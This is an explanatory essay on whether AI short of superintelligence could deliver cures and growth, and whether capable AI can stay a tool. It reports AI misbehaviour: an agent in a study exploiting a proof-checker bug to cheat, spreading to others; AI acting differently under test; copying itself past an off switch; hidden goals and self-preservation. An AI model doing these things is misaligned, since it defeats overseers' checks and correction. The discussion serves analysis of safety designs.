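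Replacing an AI that is ten times as fast as people with an infinitely fast one saves less than five months. If AI could speed up only drug discovery, systems well short of superintelligence would therefore save most of the time that superintelligence could.

Amodei's forecast therefore needs much shorter trials as well. He thinks a drug that works really well could get through them in about a year. If discovery took 0.4 years and everything after it took one year, the whole process would take 1.4 years and be 8.6 times faster, mostly because of the shorter trials.

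The formula covers the time each drug takes, but not how many drugs researchers develop at once. If AI supplied ten times as many good candidates and companies tested them all in parallel, each would still need eight years of trials, but ten times as many drugs would then reach patients. Amodei predicts something like this, with a fixed delay but a great deal of work done in parallel. But every extra trial needs money, doctors and volunteers, and rare diseases have few patients to recruit.

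### Could more intelligence shorten the trials too?

The drug example assumes that AI changes nothing after discovery. A more intelligent system might choose candidates that are more likely to work, or find drugs so effective that trials can be shorter. It might even replace some trials with simulations.

Choosing better drugs to test could matter a great deal, because roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If half of the drugs tested succeeded, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. There is still little evidence that AI can achieve this. Rentosertib, the AI-designed lung drug, has reached its final trial, but that trial will take years, and one drug is not enough to estimate a success rate.

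A stronger argument is that more effective drugs would need shorter trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to tell a small benefit from chance. Halving the size of the benefit roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. Researchers can also detect a powerful drug's effect sooner. Suppose a drug that slows the decline of Alzheimer's patients by a quarter takes 18 months to produce a clear difference from a placebo. If patients decline steadily, a drug that stopped the decline entirely would produce the same difference in four and a half months.

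Amodei's main example is the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months. They were highly effective, but they also had advantages that few drugs have. Governments paid for manufacturing in advance, and the virus was spreading so fast that researchers soon had enough infections to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's would take much longer, because healthy volunteers may not develop the disease for decades. Even when a drug is very effective, researchers also have to wait for rare or delayed side effects to appear.

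Replacing trials with simulations would save the most time. AlphaFold shows that a computer can sometimes replace a slow experiment, although its predictions of how proteins fit together still need checking in the laboratory. Predicting how a drug will affect a whole person over several years is much harder. Genewein and colleagues write that even a superintelligence might have to study living organisms in real time, because it could not simulate them precisely enough.

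*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) is more optimistic about research as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that when experiments are scarce, it is worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on planning each one and analysing its results. In their model, achieving a century of technological progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for physical experiments and equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, AI's research effort grows ten-million-fold in the ten years after it matches the combined research ability of humans.

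However, this would be an average over all fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that the world could see a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none, provided mathematics, computer science and other fields that depend mainly on thought or simulation advanced enough. They also expect less explosive progress in some areas, including drug development. They could therefore be right about technology even if Amodei is wrong about diseases.

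### Weak links in the economy

Bottlenecks also affect whole economies. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) describe production as a large set of tasks that must all be done, and they call the scarcest tasks "weak links". For example, a restaurant with unlimited recipes still needs cooks.

The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share c of the economy's costs, and that nothing else changes. Total output is then multiplied by:

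(1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ))

If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and, as in the drug example, infinite productivity in a third of the economy makes total output 1.5 times as large. Jones and Tonetti chose one third as a rough share for all the work that people could do remotely on a computer. They prefer a σ of 0.3, which gives a gain of about 18%. A σ of 0.75 would more than triple output. For software, which makes up about 2% of the US economy, infinite productivity adds about 2% to output when σ is 0.5.

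These calculations understate the likely gain because they count displaced workers as idle. Many would move to the tasks that AI could not do, which would relieve the shortage there.

History gives the general idea some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones as noting that the computers on people's desks are about 100 million times as powerful as the best ones of the early 1970s. People's productivity has grown far less than that.

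In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation speeds up research, which makes further automation possible. If AI continues the pattern seen since 1950, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060. In practice, this means growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. Income becomes infinite only if machines can eventually do every essential task. If 5% of tasks always need a person, infinite productivity in the other 95% multiplies output by only about 3.6 when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3. Their examples of such tasks include running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

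One weakness is that Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated in the past. If the true rate was half ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu made a much lower forecast, estimating that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate only a small share of tasks in that time, and would save modest amounts on each. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and got 0.7 points a year. Today's agents can do much more than the chatbots of 2024, so Acemoglu's estimate is out of date as a guide to what AI can do. He may still be right that firms will be slow to use it.

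### Models of explosive growth

Other economists use similar mathematics to predict that growth could become explosive, which usually means more than 30% a year. At that rate the world economy would double in less than three years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimate about a 50% chance of explosive growth by the end of the century.

Their main assumption is that AI can replace human workers in most or all tasks. Companies can buy more machines today, but investment can't quickly produce more people. If AI could do people's jobs, investment would produce workers as well. The extra output would pay for more AI workers, some of which would do research that made the rest more productive, and growth would speed up with each round.

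Erdil and Besiroglu find that explosive growth is possible even without the research. They calculate that an AI worker might cost about $15,000, based on the price of computer chips and an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. If it were as productive as an average American, and society invested about 20% of its income, the economy could grow by 30% a year. They consider regulation one of the most serious obstacles, though they doubt governments could hold AI back for long without lasting global coordination.

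Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a more detailed model in which growing investment in computing lets AI automate more tasks. In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Potlogea and Ho report that growth may exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it can do roughly 50% to 70%. They then added three obstacles: AI companies could not capture all the value they created, investors were unsure how far automation would go, and displaced workers never found other work. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

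Potlogea and Ho do not trust the model's exact numbers. With its standard settings, it predicts 23% growth in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely, and puts the best level of AI investment at $25 trillion in 2025 alone. One reason is that it assumes software can replace people even in physical work, when in practice many tasks would need robots. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper on the model, adds that it leaves out laws that might reserve some jobs, such as judge, for people. Tasks in the model also substitute for one another more easily than in Jones and Tonetti's, with an elasticity of about 0.6 compared with 0.3. However, Potlogea and Ho say that even much tighter bottlenecks rarely prevented very fast growth.

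In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy in which AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth still becomes explosive within six years. The result depends on discoveries in one field helping other fields, and on higher output paying for more research. These effects must be strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

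Jones and Tonetti also find that growth becomes explosive if machines can eventually do everything. The dispute is therefore mostly about how soon AI and robots could take over the tasks that are hardest to automate, and whether some tasks will always need people. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

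None of the models requires superintelligence for explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu's AI worker only has to match an average employee, but across nearly the whole economy. A ban on superintelligence alone would still permit such workers, while Aguirre's proposal, which also rules out full AGI, might not. Superintelligence could still make explosive growth start sooner, for instance by solving the remaining problems in robotics.

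The economic data from 2026 cannot yet show which model is right. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Total output has not changed nearly as much. We would expect this if weak links hold the economy back, but also if firms need more time to put AI to use.

Epoch AI also estimates that official statistics understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points, because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country. That correction would be larger than all the extra growth Acemoglu expected from AI. But it reflects sales of AI chips, and is little evidence of whether the firms using AI have become more productive.

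*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward. A hospital needs staff, drugs, electricity and working computers to treat patients, so improving only the computers helps a little, but an attack that disables them can stop treatment. An AI that was superhuman only at hacking could therefore do great harm long before AI made people much richer.

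### Sorting the hoped-for benefits

The table lists the benefits people most often hope for and the main limit on each. The last column is a judgement about what superintelligence would add to existing AI.

| Benefit | Main limit today | Would superintelligence plausibly make the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Open problems in mathematics | Intelligence | Yes, for problems that today's models cannot solve |
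| Cures for poorly understood diseases | Knowledge of the disease, then time in trials | Yes for finding what to test, less for testing it |
| Ending ageing | Knowledge of the biology, and decades of follow-up | Possibly, if biology allows it at all |
| Clean energy | Money, permits and construction, plus engineering for fusion | Perhaps for fusion, but not much for solar or existing nuclear power |
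| Limiting climate change | Political will and money | Mainly by making clean technology cheaper |
| Reducing poverty | Investment and the quality of government | Probably only a little |

Mathematics is the clearest case of a benefit held back by a lack of intelligence, because it needs almost nothing except thought. Today's models have already solved famous problems, so superintelligence would matter only for the ones they can't solve.

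Nobody fully understands what causes Alzheimer's, so an AI system that could work it out might achieve something that more money alone would not. Amodei thinks better ways of measuring what happens in the brain would reveal the cause, and that prevention might then be fairly simple. He adds that damage already done may be very hard to reverse, so people already ill might benefit least.

By contrast, doctors can already treat malaria, and people die of it mainly because treatment does not reach them in time. Superintelligence would not build clinics or pay nurses. But new science can sometimes make a delivery problem easier. A weak health system could much more easily deliver a malaria vaccine that worked after a single dose than treat every new infection. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI.

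Ending ageing seems the benefit most likely to require superintelligence, because human scientists are so far from achieving it. Amodei thinks human lifespans could double to about 150 years, though he says that letting people live as long as they want may be biologically impossible.

Testing would be a serious obstacle here, since a trial that waits to see whether people live longer could take decades. Amodei hopes for biomarkers, measurements such as blood tests that would quickly show whether a drug is slowing ageing. But researchers would first have to show that people with better scores live longer. Blood samples that hospitals stored decades ago could help, since many of the donors' later histories are known. But those samples could not show whether a new drug that improved the score would also lengthen lives.

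People have made huge progress in energy without advanced AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that solar panels cost less than a two-hundredth of what they did in 1976. The main obstacles to solar power now are building power lines, storing electricity and getting permission to build. Nuclear power has worked for decades, and its problems are cost, regulation and public opposition. Fusion is different because engineers have not yet built a working power station. A superintelligence might design a better reactor, but somebody would still have to build and test it.

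Limiting climate change is harder still, because countries have to agree on who pays. Amodei hopes AI will make clean technology so cheap that many of the objections disappear. This is plausible for electricity, but removing carbon dioxide from the air would always take enormous amounts of energy and equipment.

Amodei is less confident about poverty than about disease, partly because corruption and weak institutions make poverty harder to reduce. In his "dream scenario", AI helps poor countries to grow by 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. But at that rate, the region's income per person would rise from about $2,000 to only about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's is around $13,000, so catching up to that level would take about ten years.

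His own historical example also suggests that superintelligence is not essential. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century, and human officials made the decisions that led to that growth. Other governments could already copy some of those policies, but officials who profit from the existing system have little reason to.

A superintelligence could bypass such officials if governments handed economic decisions over to it. Amodei opposes this, even if an AI could do the job well. He would like "AI finance ministers and central bankers" to help poor countries, but those countries' governments would have to choose to adopt them, and he expects many to be sceptical.

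## Can very capable AI be kept as a tool?

A government that wanted an AI's help with its economy, but wanted officials to keep making the decisions, would need a system that only advises. Karnofsky had something like this in mind in 2012 when he used Google Maps as a model for safe AI. Since then, several researchers and one large company have tried to work out how an extremely capable AI could remain a tool. Aguirre's 2025 proposal comes closest to a policy, because it covers what to forbid as well as what to build.

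### Aguirre's proposal

In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre sorts AI systems by their autonomy, generality and capability, and considers systems with only one of these properties the least worrying. One of his examples is a program that bids in auctions, which is autonomous but can only bid. Another is a small language model, which is general enough to discuss almost any subject, but does so with limited skill and takes no action. A third is AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go but can't do anything else.

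Systems with two of the three properties are more useful but riskier, and Aguirre thinks they would take hard work to manage. A system that could answer expert questions in any field, for example, would be general and capable but passive. He would forbid only the full combination, because a system with all three properties could replace people and whole organisations, and he believes nobody could control it. When one property is missing, people keep some way of stopping the system. AlphaGo cannot make plans about anything except Go, a passive system has no effect until somebody acts on its answers, and a weak agent is easy to catch. He compares tools to a chainsaw, which can kill but, unlike a pet tiger, does nothing until someone picks it up.

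This rule seems to exclude any system that does many things very well without constant supervision. Aguirre would recover some of that usefulness with composite systems. A hospital planning a patient's cancer treatment might use one program that reads scans, another that predicts how the tumour will respond to each drug and a third that searches the medical literature, with ordinary software passing results between them. Some components might be black boxes, meaning that nobody can follow how they reach their answers, but none would come close to AGI. Aguirre would have them communicate in a form people can read, even though a code of their own would probably be faster, so that the doctors could see where a recommendation came from. The whole system could then be general and highly capable, provided people kept strict control of it.

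Strict control has two parts. People have to be closely involved and make the important decisions. Wherever the system acts on its own, its developers have to guarantee limits on what it will do, state the probability of failure, and justify that figure. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already do this, for example when they calculate the average time between failures of a part.

Testing alone can support only modest guarantees. If a system passes all n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure, and the tests have to resemble real use. An AI that behaved differently when it detected a test could pass all of them.

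Aguirre therefore hopes that developers can write down a property, such as that a person can always shut the system down, and prove mathematically that the program has it. Today this works for short programs and simple properties, and he expects AI that writes proofs to extend it to larger programs. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 support this hope. But a proof covers only the property that someone wrote down, as the mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof showed, and "a person can shut it down" is much harder to define precisely than a question about fluids. For instance, a proof that the off switch stops a program would not cover a copy that the program had already placed on another computer.

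Aguirre's claim that tools can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants" depends on how much people can do with modest systems. He notes that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of GPT-4. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who guessed that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if nobody trained a larger one. A company could also split a fixed computing budget evenly between general training and training in one field. Aguirre thinks this would produce superhuman ability in that field, backed by nearly human general intelligence. That combination would suit jobs like driving, which look narrow but need a lot of knowledge about the world.

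None of these arguments includes a calculation of what people would lose. Aguirre accepts that cures would come later but does not estimate how much later.

He thinks tools are probably manageable as long as they stay about as powerful as the best systems available when he was writing, which was before the models that proved famous conjectures in 2026.

### Four other designs

Aguirre credits the idea of composite systems partly to Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology. In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argued that people were wrong to picture advanced AI as a single mind. He expected companies to develop a growing range of AI services, each with a bounded task, a budget and a deadline. One might translate documents and another might design circuits. Another would develop new services, so customers could order ones that did not yet exist.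 He called the result "comprehensive AI services".

In this picture, AI could speed up AI research without any single system having long-term aims. Drexler thought the whole collection of services could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could. He accepted that somebody might still build a dangerous agent, but thought that by then everyone else would have very capable services to defend themselves with.

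AI companies have only partly followed this path. They give coding agents tasks with clear end points, much as Drexler expected. But they have found it easier to train one general model and use it for everything than to build a separate service for each task.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a single, very general system without agency. One part would come up with theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Human scientists could ask it which experiment would best tell two theories apart, then run the experiment themselves. It could also check actions proposed by other AI systems. Bengio and his colleagues do not rule out superintelligence forever, since they hope Scientist AI could help people build it more safely.

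*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train the part that predicts. Today's language models first learn to continue text that people wrote, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. By contrast, if a company's website claimed that its drug was safe, the predictor's training data would record only that the company wrote this. The predictor would have to separately estimate the probability that the drug is safe from all the evidence, including the company's interest in selling it.

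The predictor would also learn from a fixed set of data, and its developers would never reward it for what happened after it gave an answer, so training would give it no reason to influence anything. By contrast, a forecaster who earns a bonus for accuracy and can also make it rain has a motive to make it rain. Genewein and colleagues raise this problem for question-answering systems in general, since a system whose goal is to reduce its future errors gains from making the world more predictable or steering users towards easier questions.

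Bengio and his co-authors try to put a limit on the remaining danger:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that do equally well on the training objective, before training has favoured any of them. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. Suppose a harmful plan could succeed only if the predictor wrongly classified ten steps as safe, and an untrained predictor had a one in ten chance of making each mistake. If the mistakes were independent, one untrained predictor in ten billion would make all ten. Even if training multiplied that share by a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be one in ten million.

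However, the mistakes might not be independent, because a predictor with a hidden goal could make all ten for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a goal would be rare, since training never rewards it. That is plausible, but nobody has measured C or R for a real system. The paper also lists requirements for sorting claims from facts but doesn't supply a program that does it. The limit does not apply to honest errors, deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the predictor.

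Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" is the only one of the four designs backed by a large company. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wants systems that focus on particular problems and have little autonomy. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he predicts that this approach would bring "almost all the benefits" of AI without the most extreme risks. Despite the name, a system that stayed within one field would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

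His main example is MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It got 85% of them right, while doctors got about 20% at best. The doctors worked without colleagues or reference books, so the real gap is probably smaller. MAI-DxO runs on general-purpose models, which it directs to act as a panel of doctors. It is narrow only because Microsoft set it up that way, and the same models could do something quite different with other instructions.

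Microsoft has since drafted a code of conduct for its own models, a 37-page document published in September, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. The code forbids models to resist correction or shutdown, expand their own goals or hide their reasoning, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. A model that can't finish a task without breaking a rule must fail the task. The code is not yet in use, but a revised version is due to guide models from 2027, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*.

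Belova and colleagues propose societies of specialist models, which resemble Drexler's services but are intended mainly to save energy and improve reasoning. Developers would use a map of a field's concepts to generate exercises, then train a small model on them until it could combine ideas as an expert does. Only the specialists needed for a question would run, some of them on a phone, and an organisation could replace one without retraining the rest. The design would also make each part easier to check, though they do not offer it as a way to control superintelligence.

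The table compares what each design gives up and where people would still make decisions.

| Design | What it gives up | Where people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI services | One system that can run a long, open-ended project | When they order a service and set its limits |
| Scientist AI | Acting on its own, and learning from the results | When they choose questions and act on the answers |
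| Humanist superintelligence | Some autonomy and some capability | When they set a model's task, and whenever they correct it or shut it down |
| Societies of specialists | Depth in fields that nobody has mapped well | When they choose the specialists and use the combined answer |

### Why agents tend to win

The best-known objection to tool AI comes from Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Part of his argument is that agents have an economic advantage over tools because they don't have to wait for a person. A trading firm that lets its program buy and sell will usually beat one whose staff confirm every trade, and the slower firm will either copy its rival or lose its customers.

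Gwern also argues that being able to act makes an AI system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to look at, decide when a problem needs more thought, and call on other programs. This helps even when the user only wants an answer. For example, the agents that solved the physics problems in 2026 wrote and ran their own programs and searched the web. Banning actions in the outside world might leave these abilities mostly intact, but banning all independent choices would make the answers worse.

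Genewein and colleagues agree with much of this. They think a system could in theory be superintelligent without pursuing its own goals. But human feedback is slow and expensive, so developers have a strong reason to reduce it. Genewein and colleagues expect the systems with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous.

The AI agents of 2026 show what companies gain from using them. Genewein and colleagues mention one project in which AI translated Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks. In another, AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted fixes. Microsoft has the same incentive to build agents. In the announcement *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) says that the company's systems "must remain tools", but he also introduces a general reasoning model and a coding model built for agents.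 A week later, in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*, Okemwa (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was pushing for AI agents to be treated like employees.

One reply is that waiting for a person slows some tasks far more than others. If an agent finishes a programming task in 20 minutes and a person needs an hour to check its decisions, the task takes four times as long. If a researcher spends the same hour checking the plan for a three-week experiment on cells, the delay is about 0.2%. Tools should therefore compete well in much of medicine, where experiments and trials already take most of the time. They would do worse in software and finance, and worst in defending computers against attackers who use their own agents.

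Defenders of tools can also point out that laws constrain markets. A drug company could make money faster by skipping trials, but regulators do not let it. A similar rule for AI could remove much of the agents' advantage, if governments could agree on what to forbid and enforce the ban.

Bengio and his co-authors argue that a separate program could use the predictor's probabilities to choose useful experiments. The program's goal would be written out where people could read it. This answers Gwern's claim about intelligence in principle, but nobody has yet shown that a system built this way can match the best agents.

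### How a predictor becomes an agent

Even if a company sells only a tool, its customers may turn it into an agent. Suppose a predictor can estimate how likely a plan is to succeed. Given a goal, a short program could use the predictor to estimate how likely each of a thousand possible actions is to help, then carry out the best one. It could then feed the result back into the predictor and repeat the process. The predictor would still only produce estimates, but combined with the program it would pursue a goal through many steps.

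Within about two weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023, a developer published AutoGPT, a program that repeatedly prompted the model for the next step and then tried to carry it out. It worked badly, often repeating steps without making progress, because the model was weak. A stronger model in the same kind of loop would do better.

Aguirre concedes in a footnote to Keep The Future Human that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models that are poor at planning, or that avoid questions about what to do. Either limit would make the tool less useful. Chemists who ask which compound to make next and doctors who ask for the best treatment are both asking what to do.

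Bengio replies differently because he expects people to build agents anyway. He worries that today's training can give a model unintended aims that nobody can see. If only a separate program acts as an agent, people can at least inspect its goal, and the predictor can check each action before it happens. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor would estimate what the patch might break, and the wider system would add its own checks and controls.

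This would be an improvement over an agent with hidden aims, but it does not help when the person writing the program wants to do harm, since they can leave out the check. The remaining defence is to control who has the predictor. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for such loops and cut off the user. If the company publishes the model for anyone to download, users can remove any safeguards, as Aguirre himself warns.

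### When the parts add up to an agent

Aguirre's composite system would by design have two of his three properties, high generality and high capability, so only the limits on its autonomy would keep it out of the forbidden group. Belova and colleagues likewise expect a society of specialists to approach the breadth of AGI as people add more specialists. Building the system from many parts should do little to reassure someone who fears AGI because of what it could do.

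A group can also have aims that none of its parts has. A company may pursue the same market for 50 years even if all its original employees leave. Drexler's services might together pursue a lasting aim in a similar way if each one's output became the next one's task, even though every task had a deadline.

Experiments with groups of agents show how quickly keeping AI as a tool can go wrong. Genewein and colleagues describe a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the problems became too hard, one agent found a bug in the proof-checking program that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread, and other agents were soon using it on unsolved problems.

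What happened next supports the other side. Some of the agents objected to the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think the experimenters could have contained the problem if they had given these agents a way to report it. People can put such checks between the parts of a composite system, limit what each part can use and read the messages the parts exchange. They can't do this nearly as well inside a single large model, where the reasoning takes place in billions of numbers.

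So a composite system is easier to supervise than one large model of the same ability, at least while its parts communicate in readable language and somebody reads what they write. But it should not be counted as a set of narrow tools, because guarantees for each component would not guarantee the whole system, which Aguirre's numbers would have to cover.

### When people only press "approve"

All five proposals rely on people at some point, and people are not very good at checking a machine that is usually right. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they thought came from an AI. The most experienced were correct about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. Doctors using AI can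 still do better than doctors alone, as the Swedish screening trial found, but a doctor's approval is weak evidence that she would have noticed a mistake.

AI can write code much faster than people can review it. AI wrote the 500,000 lines of the new version of Bun in under two weeks. On the rough assumption that a careful programmer can review 300 lines an hour, reading them all would take more than 1,600 hours, or about ten months of full-time work. Insisting on a full review would lose most of the benefit, so in practice a company would run automatic tests and read only selected parts. People would still have the final say, but they would approve most of the program without reading it.

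A sensible reply is that people should approve far fewer things. They could set the goal, decide on steps that are hard to undo, and leave routine choices to the system. Their employers could also test them, as airports test security staff by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans.

Another AI could filter the rest, which is how Bengio would use Scientist AI. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and a filter catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe ones. People would then review about 1,010 actions a day, which is manageable, and one harmful action would get through every ten days. But about 99% of the flagged actions would be harmless, so the reviewers would get used to dismissing warnings. A better filter would raise fewer false alarms, but people would also trust it more.

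These methods can keep people in control of the decisions they consider. But someone has to choose which decisions those are, and busy organisations will want to shorten the list. The strength of Aguirre's requirement that people make the "key" decisions therefore depends on how "key" is defined.

### Which weaknesses engineers could fix

Researchers could settle some of these objections by building and testing the systems. Nobody knows yet whether a predictor trained like Scientist AI would be as capable as an ordinary frontier model, or whether it would be free of hidden goals. Developers also need better ways to state and prove safety properties, and to predict how a group of AI systems will behave. These are hard technical problems, but a company could work on them without its competitors' agreement.

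People turn AI tools into agents mostly because of incentives. Even with a perfect predictor, a customer could still write a loop that acts on its predictions, or a manager could tell staff to approve them faster. The people who gain from the extra speed are often not the ones who would be harmed. Rules about who may run the strongest models, and who pays when an agent causes damage, would do more to keep AI a tool than better training would.

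Aguirre wants to limit the computation that companies can use for a single model. He thinks this would make composite systems, which take more engineering effort, the practical choice as well as the safer one. But the limit would have to apply to everyone, or the companies that obeyed it would fall behind.

Suleyman has been fairly open about the drawbacks of his approach. "We'll happily trade some autonomy for control", he wrote in September 2026, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *If this is how AI is developed*. He had already acknowledged in his 2025 essay that less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely, and that companies and governments would have to coordinate to prevent this. Microsoft can make its own models fail a task rather than break a rule, but its customers can then take the task to a company whose agents will finish it.

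## What would be lost by waiting?

Even if the slower development Suleyman describes works, people will die while they wait for cures. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from age-related disease. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all of these deaths, about 62 million more people would die for each year of delay.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) puts the cost of waiting at the centre of his argument. He takes a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by how they affect people who already exist, and asks what arrival date for superintelligence would give those people the longest and best lives. He concludes that, under a wide range of assumptions, it should arrive fairly soon. This surprised many readers, because Bostrom still thinks superintelligence could kill everyone and had done more than almost anyone to persuade people of that risk.

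### Surgery or Russian roulette

Opponents of superintelligence often compare building it to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months. The operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds he gains many healthy years. Whether he should have the operation, and when, depends on the odds, on how much he could gain, and on whether a better surgeon will be available soon.

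Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, though later.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, he supposes, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, which works out at a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or around 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

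(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. If success gave people only 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%.

Most of the 97% therefore comes from the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing, which may not be biologically possible. If lifespans rose to 150 years, as Amodei guesses, the average person would have about 120 years left and the limit would fall to 67%. That is still an enormous risk, because a person-affecting calculation gives so much weight to longer lives.

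Average life expectancy also doesn't show who benefits. On the web forum LessWrong, one reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked why Bostrom assumed that everyone would get the treatment. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, so the limit would still be 77%, but nine people in ten would be risking their lives without getting the treatment. The model also leaves out futures worse than death. Another reader worried that a few people might control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

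### How long to wait

Most people who want to slow AI down would eventually accept superintelligence if it became safe enough. Bostrom therefore uses his next model to work out how long to wait while researchers make it safer.

Let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch and m1 the lower rate after a successful one. Let p be the risk that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose that safety research reduces p at a steady rate k. A year's delay then has one cost and two benefits:

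- A share m0 of people die during the year, and each loses an expected (1 − p)/m1 years of life after launch.
- Everyone else lives through the year, and their chance of surviving the launch rises by about k · p, which is worth k · p/m1 years.

It is worth waiting until the cost equals the benefits:

m0 · (1 − p)/m1 = 1 + k · p/m1

Solving for p gives the level of risk at which to launch:

p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k)

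The appendix to Bostrom's paper contains the same rule, written as a formula for the waiting time.

This example uses the death rates from Bostrom's paper, 1/40 and 1/1,400, but is not from the paper. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and k is 0.1, so that the risk falls by about a tenth each year. Under the formula, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 19%, which takes about nine years. In the model, 21% of people die during the wait, but the rest face a much safer launch. Average life expectancy rises from 700 years to about 900. Bostrom gives a wait of 9.4 years for nearly the same case. The table shows some of his other results.

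| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A short wait is best when safety research is very fast, because the work is finished soon, and often when it is very slow, because waiting then achieves little. The longest waits are best when research moves at a moderate pace and the starting risk is high.

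Better safety research reduces the risk at launch more than it shortens the wait. If it doubled k to 0.2 in the example, the best wait would fall from about nine years to under eight, and the risk at launch from 19% to 11%. People who want to launch early and people who want to wait both have reason to fund this research.

Nobody has measured k, and the risk may not fall at all during a delay. If companies spend the time building more capable systems, the risk from launching the newest one could rise even while safety research makes progress. The model applies only if the delay holds back capability, or if safety research advances faster than capability does.

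### What tool AI does to the answer

In the formula, m0 is the death rate people would face without superintelligence, so anything that lowers it reduces what is lost by waiting. The more tool AI can do for medicine without superintelligence, the longer it makes sense to wait.

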